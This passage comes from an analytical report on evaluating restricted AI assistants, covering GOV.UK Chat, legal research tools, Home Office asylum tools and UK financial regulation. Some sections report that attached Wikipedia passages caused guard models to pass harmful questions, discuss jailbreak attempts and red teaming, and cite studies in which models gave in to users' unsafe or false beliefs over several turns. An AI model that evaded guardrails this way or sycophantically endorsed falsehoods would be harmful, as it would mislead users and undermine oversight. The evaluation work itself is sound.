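The same method works on guardrails. Adding harmless background text to a question shouldn't change whether the question is safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five language models acting as guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two sizes of GPT-oss. The guards judged each of 6,795 harmful questions twice, once on its own and once with five retrieved Wikipedia passages attached. They also judged more than 54,000 answers by eight models, once with the passages and once without.

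The added passages reversed an average of 10.9% of verdicts on questions and 8.4% of verdicts on answers. Of the reversals on questions, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, as did 64% of the 150 reversals on answers that the researchers checked by hand. Llama Guard 4 did worst on questions, changing 24% of its verdicts, nearly always from right to wrong. As a result, about a fifth of harmful questions got past it only because of the added passages.

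A single passage was enough to cause much of the effect. The passages also reversed about 14% of verdicts on harmless questions, but most of those changes corrected false alarms. The most likely explanation is that encyclopaedia text makes a guard more likely to classify any question near it as safe, which reduces false alarms but also causes the guard to miss harmful questions.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither came close to solving the problem. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its reversal rate by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Instructing the guards to ignore the retrieved text reduced reversals for three of the five guards on questions and for all five on answers. But for four of the guards, a larger share of the remaining reversals on questions were harmful. The operator can withhold the retrieved text from guards that don't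 need it, but a grounding check does need it, and so does any check on whether an answer selects facts in a way that steers the user.

These guards look for dangerous content rather than regulated advice, so the percentages may not apply to an advice detector. But the study shows why a guardrail that passed its tests in isolation needs testing again inside the full assistant, where its input may also include passages, earlier messages and the operator's instructions. Llama Guard 4's reversal rate also varied with the model that drafted the answers, and was lowest for Gemma 7B and highest for GPT-oss-20B.

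Other faults appear only when the parts are connected. The guardrail may flag a draft correctly while the website displays it anyway, or a repair step may remove the warning that made the draft acceptable. A set of passages may be too long for the guard's input, as happened with Llama Guard 2 when the researchers attached eight or more. Testing the full system shows what the user would have seen, but separate tests are still worth running because they show which part failed.

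### Passing once and passing every time

Because a language model's answers vary between runs, a test that asks each question once will miss many failures.

To measure consistency, a tester runs a question *n* times and counts the *c* correct answers. The estimated chance that *k* attempts would all succeed is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain no failure. Suppose an assistant gets the minimum pension age right in five runs out of six. Its accuracy on a single try is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are free of failures, so its chance of four correct answers is just 33%.

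In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used this measure on current models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, all easy for people, and asked each model every question six times. A model's strict score is its estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
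|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Opus is less than 7 points behind Astra on a single try but more than 29 points behind on the strict score. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Most groups that a leading model failed had only one troublesome question, so a tester who tried only one wording could easily have missed it. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the detail that made this one different, a mistake that testers can check for by making small changes to the facts in a question.

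The researchers chose questions because earlier models had answered them wrongly, and most of the errors involved reading images. The best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the text-only groups. A pension assistant probably won't match these exact rates, but its score should fall when every run has to succeed.

Scores can drop sharply on tasks closer to a bank's work. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), models used about 700 documents on products and procedures to serve simulated customers. The best setup completed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt, and none completed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. Those models are now several generations old, and the tasks involved changing accounts as well as answering questions. Even when the researchers gave the models the right documents, the best one completed only 39.7% of tasks on one attempt, so poor searching was only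 part of the problem.

### When the user keeps pushing

Users may argue with an answer they dislike. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 scripted five-turn conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief, such as that worrying symptoms don't need a doctor. The patient asks a question, appeals in turn to personal experience, friends and something they have read, and then demands agreement. A physician checked the expected safe position for every case.

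| Turn | Replies that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | 5.9% |
| 2. Personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3. Friends and family | 39.0% |
| 4. Outside material | 73.4% |
| 5. Demand for agreement | 75.7% |

A test that stopped after the first reply would have made these models look fairly safe. Many replies at the third turn were too vague to count as safe or unsafe, so the dip in unsafe agreement there isn't really a recovery. Unsafe agreement over the whole conversation fell from 58.0% to 43.9% when the models were explicitly told not to give in. GPT-5.4 Mini resisted best, but it still gave an unsafe agreement at least once in half of its conversations.

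Most of the 20 models were small or old, and a language model graded the replies, counting any that supported the belief as unsafe even if they included warnings. But stronger models also gave in during Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (2026), in which a second language model played a user who was sure of something false and adapted each argument to the previous reply. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most resistant of the four commercial models, had either asserted the falsehood or failed to correct it at the outset in 25% of conversations by turn 5 and 65% by turn 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure rose from 51% to 97% between the same turns.

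Few pension members will argue for 25 turns, and none of these models had an approved passage to answer from or a guardrail checking its output. An assistant with both may well keep answering correctly for longer. Its operator can test this by running such conversations through the whole system and recording the turn at which the first bad answer reaches the user.

### Red teaming

All the cases so far were planned in advance. In red teaming, testers look for cases that the plan left out. The testers may be staff from another department, outside security specialists, or subject experts such as pension advisers and nurses, who know which plausible answer would do the most damage. Some teams also use language models to generate and vary large numbers of prompts.

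Testers can find ways to make an assistant ignore its restrictions, disclose confidential material or give advice that no single message seemed to request. They also find more ordinary problems, such as a refusal that refers a distressed person to a helpline that has closed. Each finding shows that a failure is possible and how bad it could be.

A red team's results don't give a failure rate, because its members choose prompts that they expect to work. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean that 15% of the public's questions will get bad answers. If none succeed, the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because the attempts aren't a sample of the public's questions and 200 of them may be variations on four ideas. The team may also have found nothing because it lacked time, skill or access. A clean result is more informative if the report states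 who the testers were, how long they worked, which version they tested and which subjects they covered.

Zhou recommends turning successful attacks into permanent test cases. This stops an old fault from returning unnoticed, but the team still has to keep looking for new ones.

### Retesting after a change

An assistant can get worse even when nobody changes its guardrails. Zhou advises rerunning a fixed set of important cases after any change to the model, the instructions or how the software ranks passages, and after any major update to the documents. The operator may not have chosen the change. For example, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation.

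An assistant that gets 940 of 1,000 cases right both before and after an update may have fixed 30 answers and broken 30 others. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, recommends comparing the two versions' decisions case by case before the new one goes live, so that staff can inspect everything it newly allows, denies or sends for review. The same comparison suits a public assistant. Because answers vary between runs, testers should run both versions several times before blaming the update for a changed answer.

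Adding a page to an assistant's sources should change some of its answers. Before a pension provider adds a page about a new rule, for example, its staff can list the test questions the page should affect and write the new expected answers. If the answer to a listed question stays the same, the search may not be finding the page. If the answer to any other question changes, the new page may have pushed a passage the assistant still needs out of the search results.

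A correct answer can also become wrong on a particular date, even if nobody has changed anything. For example, the minimum pension age will rise on 6 April 2028. The provider can prepare well in advance by running its test questions with the assistant's date set to 5 April 2028 and then to 6 April 2028.

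## How well do restricted assistants perform in use?

GOV.UK Chat is a source-restricted assistant that answers the British public's questions about tax, benefits, visas and other government services. Its operator, the Government Digital Service (GDS), has been unusually open about how the assistant works and how it performed in trials.

In 2023 the Government Digital Service invited 1,000 people to try an early version of its GOV.UK assistant, built on GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that nearly 70% of the 157 survey respondents found the answers useful. But experts who marked a sample judged the answers less accurate than GOV.UK needs. The assistant also made up a few answers, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of mistakes because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which is a problem for any official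 assistant.

### Inside GOV.UK Chat

The approved sources are the guidance pages on GOV.UK. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service (GDS), 2026) describes how software uses each page's metadata to favour authoritative, current pages, and leaves out content containing personal data. The software splits the pages into sections, keeping their headings, and searches them by meaning. It then adjusts the ranking with weights for different types of document, which GDS set with its content specialists' help.

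A language model also sorts each question by intent, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that the guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. GDS wants people who ask for advice to get a constructive way forward, even though the assistant can't advise them. The model that writes the answer has to cite the guidance it used, in a structured format that helps to keep out invented links. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the user gets a partial answer. Separate guardrails check the question and the draft answer.

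GOV.UK Chat draws on 80,000 pages of guidance, according to GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that this guidance excludes HMRC's technical manuals. One of those manuals, the *Pensions Tax Manual*, gives the 2028 rise in the minimum pension age, so GOV.UK Chat can give the new age only if an ordinary guidance page also has it.

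### One output check instead of several

By July 2024, red teamers had found problems that GDS didn't think it could fix by rewording the model's instructions. It decided to add an output guardrail, and recorded the options in *Output guardrails* (2024):

- A separate model call for each rule. This is flexible and makes it clear which rule a draft broke, but it is slower and costs more.
- One call, with all the rules in a single prompt. This is faster and cheaper, but the reason for a failure is harder to see, and a complicated prompt may work badly.
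- A model trained for the job on many synthetic examples. This could be more accurate, but someone has to build the training set and retrain the model when things change.

GDS chose the single call, using GPT-4o, to meet the deadline for a pilot. The single prompt had done well in testing, but GDS listed several things it didn't know, including whether the order of the rules in the prompt mattered and how a trained model would have compared. It wanted to watch the false-alarm rate closely, because false alarms would make the service less useful. It was less worried about missed failures, which it called "acceptable in a closed pilot".

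That seems a fair choice for a trial with invited users, but it doesn't carry over to a public service. GDS has since moved to Anthropic's Claude models and done more work on both guardrails. Neither its 2026 account of the design nor its account of the pilots gives missed-failure or false-alarm rates for either guardrail, so an outsider can't tell how well the output check works now.

### What 90% accuracy means

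Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) covers two pilots, one on the web and a later one in the GOV.UK app:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Reviewed for quality | 1,084 question-answer pairs | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. The guardrails may also have contributed, but the figures can't show how much because so much else changed between the two benchmarks.

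The meaning of "accurate" matters a lot here. GDS develops the assistant against six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** the response keeps strictly to the retrieved content.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** it addresses the question, and the assistant handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK sources bear out every fact.
- **Factual completeness:** no necessary detail is missing.
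- **Reliability:** performance and answers are consistent.
- **Reputational safety:** the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low.

Factual accuracy in this list means agreement with GOV.UK, so it is closer to groundedness than to truth. The published 90% counts only answers that assessors, who include subject experts and automated tools, judged to meet all the standards for published content. GDS notes that the "inaccurate" answers often dealt with some parts of a question but not others, so the figure doesn't mean that one answer in ten was false. Incomplete answers can still be harmful, such as one about pension ages that omits the 2028 rise. GDS hasn't split the 10% into false, unsupported and merely incomplete answers, the breakdown a user would most want.

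GDS didn't say how many answers the 90% was based on either. If it came from the 1,338 questions reviewed in the app pilot, the Wilson interval would run from 88.3% to 91.5%, so sampling error would be small. But the public can't check which answers were counted, or how many were marked by people and how many by a judge model, which also makes errors.

The assistant answered 88% of in-scope questions. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because they phrased their questions in a way that the assistant couldn't answer with confidence. GDS then let it ask clarifying questions. If the 90% applies only to answered questions, then of every 100 in-scope questions, about 79 got an answer that met the standard, 9 got one that didn't, and 12 got none.

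User surveys are a poor substitute for these measurements. In the app pilot, 73% of the 45 respondents found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023, when accuracy was clearly worse. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from 59% to 84%. Even so, satisfaction may not fall when accuracy does, because people ask the assistant when they don't know the answer and so may not notice a wrong one.

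Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. GDS considered showing the first part of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. Users liked this in testing, but GDS would first have to redesign some of its guardrails, because a check on the finished draft can't stop a sentence the user has already read.

### What 508 blocked attempts can show

During the two pilots, people made 508 attempts to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. The guardrails stopped all of them, according to the Government Digital Service.

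The failure of all 508 attempts is decent evidence that the assistant resists what curious members of the public try. If the attempts had been independent, the rule of three would put the plausible success rate below about 0.6%. They weren't independent, though, because many people will have copied the same well-known tricks. The attempts also came from trial participants, who had less reason to persist than a criminal or a journalist would.

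A more basic problem is that GDS did not explain how it identified the 508 jailbreak attempts. The guardrail's 100% success rate is evidence that it works if staff found the attempts by reading the logs. But if software counted only the questions that the guardrail had rejected as jailbreaks, the rate had to be 100%, because any attempt that got through would not have been counted.

The number is also weak evidence of whether an assistant gives accurate and permitted answers in ordinary use. MyCity told employers they could take their workers' tips when nobody was attacking it. GOV.UK Chat could have blocked all 508 attempts and still given individualised advice to someone who simply asked for it.

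The AI Security Institute and Anthropic helped GDS with the guardrails and red teaming, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Lloyd of Effra's (2026) written answer to a parliamentary question. Neither is entirely an outsider, since the institute is part of government and Anthropic supplies the model. She also referred to "independent evaluation" of the assistant's effectiveness but named no evaluator and gave no results.

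### After the launch

GDS made the assistant available in the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, and they have to opt in to use the chat (Trendall, 2026, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*).

The Government Digital Service reported "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot but gave no figures. If performance was the same and nearly all the questions were in scope, roughly 1,300 answers in those seven weeks would have fallen short of the service's standard.

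The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't easily pay for advice, ran its own test in May and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). Some of the answers were good. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant having to file a tax return, the assistant gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, mentioned that other factors could still require a return, and explained how else the tax might be collected.

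Another answer was badly wrong. When LITRG asked whether someone who gave their sister a house would owe capital gains tax, the assistant said no. But the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. LITRG didn't report which passages the assistant had retrieved, so readers can't tell whether the search missed the relevant page or the model didn't follow it, and these faults need different fixes.

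In the third example, someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they would have to give back their winter fuel payment. The assistant began with an unqualified "No". That is right if the pension is their only income, but the charge depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000. The answer went on to suggest checking this and linked to the correct guidance, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have been misled. A checker that scores claims one at a time might pass the caveat without detecting that it came too late.

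LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was probably lower than 90%, but it gave no rate and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. LITRG's conclusion and the 90% figure could both be right, because the 90% is an average across all topics. Tax, driving and benefits were among the subjects most in demand after the soft launch, so separate accuracy figures for them would be more useful than the average.

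### Legal research tools

Outsiders had tested commercial assistants for lawyers on a larger scale two years earlier. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell tools that search their legal databases and use a language model to write an answer from the results. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), a Stanford-led team, tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?*. They asked each tool 202 legal questions, following a plan they had registered in advance, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and GPT-4, with no legal database, on 43%. Searching real legal sources reduced hallucinations, but not nearly enough to justify the advertising.

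Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, a second Thomson Reuters product, each hallucinated on about 17% of questions. But Lexis+ AI answered about 65% accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a full answer to more than 60%. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would have missed this difference.

In one error, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The old cases were still in the database because lawyers need them for other purposes.

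Both vendors objected. Thomson Reuters, which had at first not given the researchers access to its Westlaw tool, complained that they had tested Practical Law on questions it wasn't meant for. After they tested the Westlaw tool as well, the company replied that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis answered that its promise had covered the linked citations, not every word of the answer. Both replies have some merit. The researchers had included deliberately awkward questions, some with false premises, so their rates don't estimate what a typical lawyer would encounter. But a customer can't inspect a vendor's internal tests, and a link to a real case doesn't help much if the case doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

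In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and human lawyers. All four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. The specialist products scored barely higher than ChatGPT, and their clearest advantage was in citing suitable authorities. The comparison did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so it doesn't show whether the tools from 2024 had improved.

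### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two AI tools when it decides asylum claims. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses claimants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Only staff use the tools, and both are supposed to keep to a fixed set of documents. Public records make it possible to compare a pilot with live use, which is rare.

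The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of two AI tools between May and December 2024. In the summary pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Staff who used the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group. Samples of the decisions showed no sign that either tool had made them better or worse, but the pilots were small and the offices weren't representative.

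The department gave all asylum decision-makers the policy search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. Open Rights Group, a campaign group, published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* in October 2026, drawing on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. It found that specialists had checked only 203 live summaries between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot.

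| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203, perhaps 0.3% of the total |
| Result | 9% removed | 22% failed a first review; 15% also failed a second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful for getting one's bearings in the case, or a low score for consistency |

The two percentages from live use are based on the same 203 summaries. At first, 45 failed (22%). Specialists then reviewed 56 a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the 203, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the 15% figure would be 10.6% to 20.3%.

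The tool may have got worse after the pilot, but we can't tell from these numbers, because the two tests measured different things. Under the department's definition, quoted in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a live summary fails if specialists don't find it useful for getting oriented in a case, or if they score its consistency at 2 or below. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a bad score on that can't make the summary fail. In the pilot, missing information was one of the two reasons for removing a summary. The live test is therefore more lenient about omissions, unless they are serious enough to make the summary useless. It may be harsher on summaries that are accurate but unhelpful. Open Rights Group itself noted that the procedure was unclear.

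The difference in what happened to the bad summaries is much more certain. In the pilot, the specialists' review worked as an output guardrail and would have removed about 90 of every 1,000 summaries before anyone relied on them. The department rolled out the tool without that guardrail. If specialists now check 0.3% of summaries, they see about 3 in 1,000. At the lower of the live failure rates, about 150 in 1,000 would be unfit, and caseworkers would receive nearly all of them.

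The 0.3% is an estimate based on about 70,000 cases in four months. That number comes from the average monthly caseload, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. If the tool produced a tenth as many summaries, specialists would still have checked only 3% of them.

The government says the caseworker is the safeguard. In *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim and that the tool can't decide one. In another answer, Norris said the department also checks samples of interviews and decisions and logs every question put to the tools. In October 2026 a spokesperson added that the Home Office regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools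 May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

Illingworth sees a contradiction in this, because the 23 minutes were saved on reading transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that people read the summary instead of the record. I don't think that quite follows, since people can read a document faster when they already know roughly what is in it.

The department's main safeguard depends on how carefully people read after they have seen a summary, and the pilot offers little evidence on that beyond their own accounts and a sample of decisions. The pilot summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which makes it slower to check a suspicious sentence. A dedicated inbox for caseworkers to report problems received seven reports in four months, probably more because people seldom report problems than because the summaries were seldom wrong.

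The policy search tool is more like the assistants discussed so far, but the evidence on it is thinner. In its pilot, users reported that 82% of queries got sufficient information and references, and 79% of the 39 people surveyed were confident that the answers accurately represented the country notes. The published evaluation doesn't mention any specialist marking the answers. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that expert testing of the tool was continuing, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped, the Electronic Immigration Network reported.

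The borders inspectorate (ICIBI) surveyed 252 asylum staff in July 2025 and reported the results in *An inspection of asylum casework*. Of the 138 who expressed a view, 72 (52%) agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, and 21 (15%) disagreed. The share agreeing was lower than the pilot's 79%, but this question covered any AI tool, and 38 people had used tools other than these two. Neither survey measured accuracy. Like the users of GOV.UK Chat, a caseworker who doesn't open the full country note can't tell what the answer left out.

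Open Rights Group, a campaign group that opposes all use of AI in immigration decisions, wants the department to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Its opposition is a reason for some caution about its conclusions, but the counts of checks and failures came from the Home Office. The inspectorate has asked the group for more information while deciding what to inspect next year, but told WIRED that it couldn't yet confirm its topics.

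### Assistants without approved sources

Government Digital Service staff believe that confining GOV.UK Chat to approved sources makes it more reliable than an ordinary chatbot. They say it scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but they published no figures for the comparison.

The charity Full Fact published the first results of its audit of general chatbots in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in 2026. Its fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to several leading models every day for ten weeks. For this first phase, they marked the responses to 22 questions by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. These questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

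Many of the chatbots' answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the most sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied UK-wide. In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time. A restricted assistant can make the same mistakes, for example by relying on a page about England that doesn't mention Scotland.

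Asking the same questions every day is a good way to find answers that change, but it doesn't estimate the overall error rate well. Asking 22 questions a day for 70 days gives 1,540 answers per chatbot, but if answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then by Kish's formula they provide only about as much information as 43 independent answers.

Other tests do report overall rates, but these can't be compared directly because the tests measure different things. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error in about 30% of general assistants' responses on news topics, with 9% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude models, fails GDS's standard about 10% of the time. The gap between 41% and 10% doesn't show that restricting Claude to approved sources removes three-quarters of its errors.

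The figures don't support that conclusion, because the NewsBench and GOV.UK Chat tests differed. NewsBench asked about subjects such as elections, Iran and the economy, where facts change daily, while most GOV.UK guidance is fairly stable. NewsBench counted any response with a verifiable error, but GDS also fails answers that are accurate but incomplete. GOV.UK Chat declines some questions, which avoids factual errors. The tests may also have used different versions of Claude. The same objections apply to the legal tools' 17%, which comes from difficult questions, and the Home Office's 22%, which relies on an unusual definition of failure.

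A fair comparison would put the same questions to both kinds of assistant on the same days, have the same people grade the answers without knowing which assistant gave them, and report refusals separately. Some of the material for this already exists for British government services. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has built a set of over 22,000 questions and answers from GOV.UK pages and tested 11 general models on it, measuring how often they were right, how often they abstained and how wordy they were. It found that the answers varied widely, with a minority of bad ones that undermine trust. However, software generated the questions from the pages, so they are probably tidier than what the public types, and each should have an answer on the site.

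## What evidence do regulators and testing bodies ask for?

The Government Digital Service and the Home Office largely decided themselves what to measure. Operators in regulated industries have less choice, because the law may require them to produce evidence. The evidence required depends on the kind of duty they are under.

An *outcome duty* requires an operator to achieve a result for its customers, or at least do what it reasonably can to. A *testing duty* requires it to carry out certain checks, and a *record-keeping duty* requires it to keep evidence of what it did.

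Suppose a pension provider's assistant tells a member that they can take their money from 55 but leaves out the 2028 rise in the minimum age. The member waits until May 2028 and finds that they are too young. Under an outcome duty, the provider is accountable for the harm, and its test results are only evidence that it took care. Under a testing duty, the provider complies if it ran the required tests properly, even though they missed this mistake. If it ran no tests, it was in breach before any member asked a question. Under a record-keeping duty, a provider that tested thoroughly but threw away the results is in breach. New York's technology office gave auditors a one-page summary of its red teaming, so it would have struggled to meet that kind of duty.

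### What a UK financial firm has to do

UK financial regulation relies mainly on an outcome duty. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including by communicating so that people can make properly informed decisions (Mills, 2026, *AI and the future of retail financial services*). Firms must do what a prudent firm could reasonably be expected to do, so a single wrong answer isn't automatically a breach.

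The FCA's Handbook also requires a firm to monitor regularly the outcomes its customers get and, where appropriate, to test its communications before customers see them (chapter PRIN 2A). It must also keep orderly records that let the FCA check its compliance (chapter SYSC 9). Buzzacott's *The FCA’s approach to AI* lists other chapters that matter for AI, including those on risk controls, outsourcing and complaints. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals accountable for parts of the business, and they may have to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent a failure.

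None of these rules was written for chatbots. They don't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of test questions, so two firms could run very different tests and both comply.

They also apply only to firms the FCA regulates. The Pensions Regulator, not the FCA, oversees workplace pension schemes run by trustees, and the Consumer Duty doesn't cover GOV.UK Chat.

### The Mills Review and general-purpose assistants

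The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He published his review on 6 July 2026, after receiving 140 written submissions. He concluded that the existing rules are broadly sound and that firms mostly want to know how to apply them to AI.

His main worry about the scope of those rules is that general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can influence what people do with their money without clearly carrying on any regulated activity. A company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a specified financial activity "by way of business", whatever technology it uses. The Treasury sets the boundary around those activities, known as the regulatory perimeter.

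Around 26% of consumers trust these tools for financial advice, according to research for the review, while only about 9% use traditional advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that only 40% of the 5,026 consumers surveyed for that research in April 2026 correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse after acting on a general-purpose tool's investment advice. Mills notes that consumer protection law may still help in some cases, but it isn't clear how well.

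Regulated firms told Mills that they can't offer the personalised support that unregulated assistants can. If a pension provider's assistant declines to say whether a member should take their pension at 55, the member can ask ChatGPT instead. The provider's guardrail has worked, but the member may still have received individualised advice from a system that the provider doesn't control, with less protection if the advice is wrong.

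Mills found no sign that technology companies wanted to make financial services a core business. But he expects the boundary to become even less clear if assistants start earning money from referrals or from companies that pay to have their products shown.

Three of his seven recommendations bear directly on this subject:

- The FCA should review the scale and effects of general-purpose assistants outside the perimeter, and finish within three to six months, which means by early January 2027. It should then decide whether to amend its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things alone.
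- It should strengthen what it expects firms to show about outcomes and controls. Mills wants testing to continue after launch, along with controls that detect when a system moves outside its expected limits.
- It should expand its AI Lab so that it can assess models itself, instead of relying on what firms and developers tell it.

These are recommendations to the regulator, so none of them puts a duty on a firm unless the FCA acts on it.

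### What the FCA had decided by December

In an FCA statement in July, the regulator's chair, Ashley Alder, welcomed the review and defended the existing approach of relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded more fully on 19 October in her speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). She said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes doesn't identify the seventh.

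Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems produce financial information or advice, but set no deadline. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it.

On the same day, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with firms and its AI Lab. The examples cover matters such as testing results across different groups of customers and assigning responsibility. They add no new requirements, but a firm that ignores them may find it harder to argue later that it acted prudently. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect the FCA to follow up with supervision and enforcement over failings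 it has detected at more than 200 companies.

Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026), so a request to move the perimeter looks unlikely for now. In late November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms that build or use AI agents. One expectation is that firms communicate transparently with consumers, according to *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

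A firm that wants more than written examples can apply to test its AI with the FCA through AI Live Testing. The FCA opened applications for the first round in July 2025 and planned to start work with the chosen firms that October. According to its feedback statement, it planned two rounds of roughly 5 to 10 firms each, but might accept more, and promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. It also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" with support from the chipmaker Nvidia.

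This is useful for the firms that take part, but they are a tiny share of those the FCA regulates. Participating firms also should not expect a certificate. Mills advised against letting his proposed assessment team at the AI Lab become a certification body. A firm remains responsible for its assistant whether or not the FCA has seen it tested, even if it bought the assistant from a supplier.

### Do general-purpose assistants already give regulated advice?

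Some lawyers doubt that these assistants fall outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), Fatchett, of FS Legal Solicitors, argues that the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny". To test that position, his team asked several widely available models for specific financial advice.

The FCA's impartial-observer test gives this argument some support. Someone might tell ChatGPT their age, savings and attitude to risk, and it might tell them to buy a particular fund. Few people would call that reply general information if a human adviser had sent it. The FCA is now asking for disclaimers, but adding one wouldn't necessarily turn the reply into general information.

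But a company that produces something that looks like advice needs authorisation only if it also meets the "by way of business" test. That test is hard to apply to a company that sells access to a tool people can use for almost any purpose. Mills left this as a question for the perimeter review. Fatchett also acknowledges "genuine legal complications" in the article.

Rusu replied that the FCA intends "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clear", according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). That is a reasonable reply to people who want new powers, but a weaker one to Fatchett, who is asking whether the existing boundary already includes these tools. Only a court can ultimately settle that question, and if the tools are already included, clearer disclaimers won't be enough.

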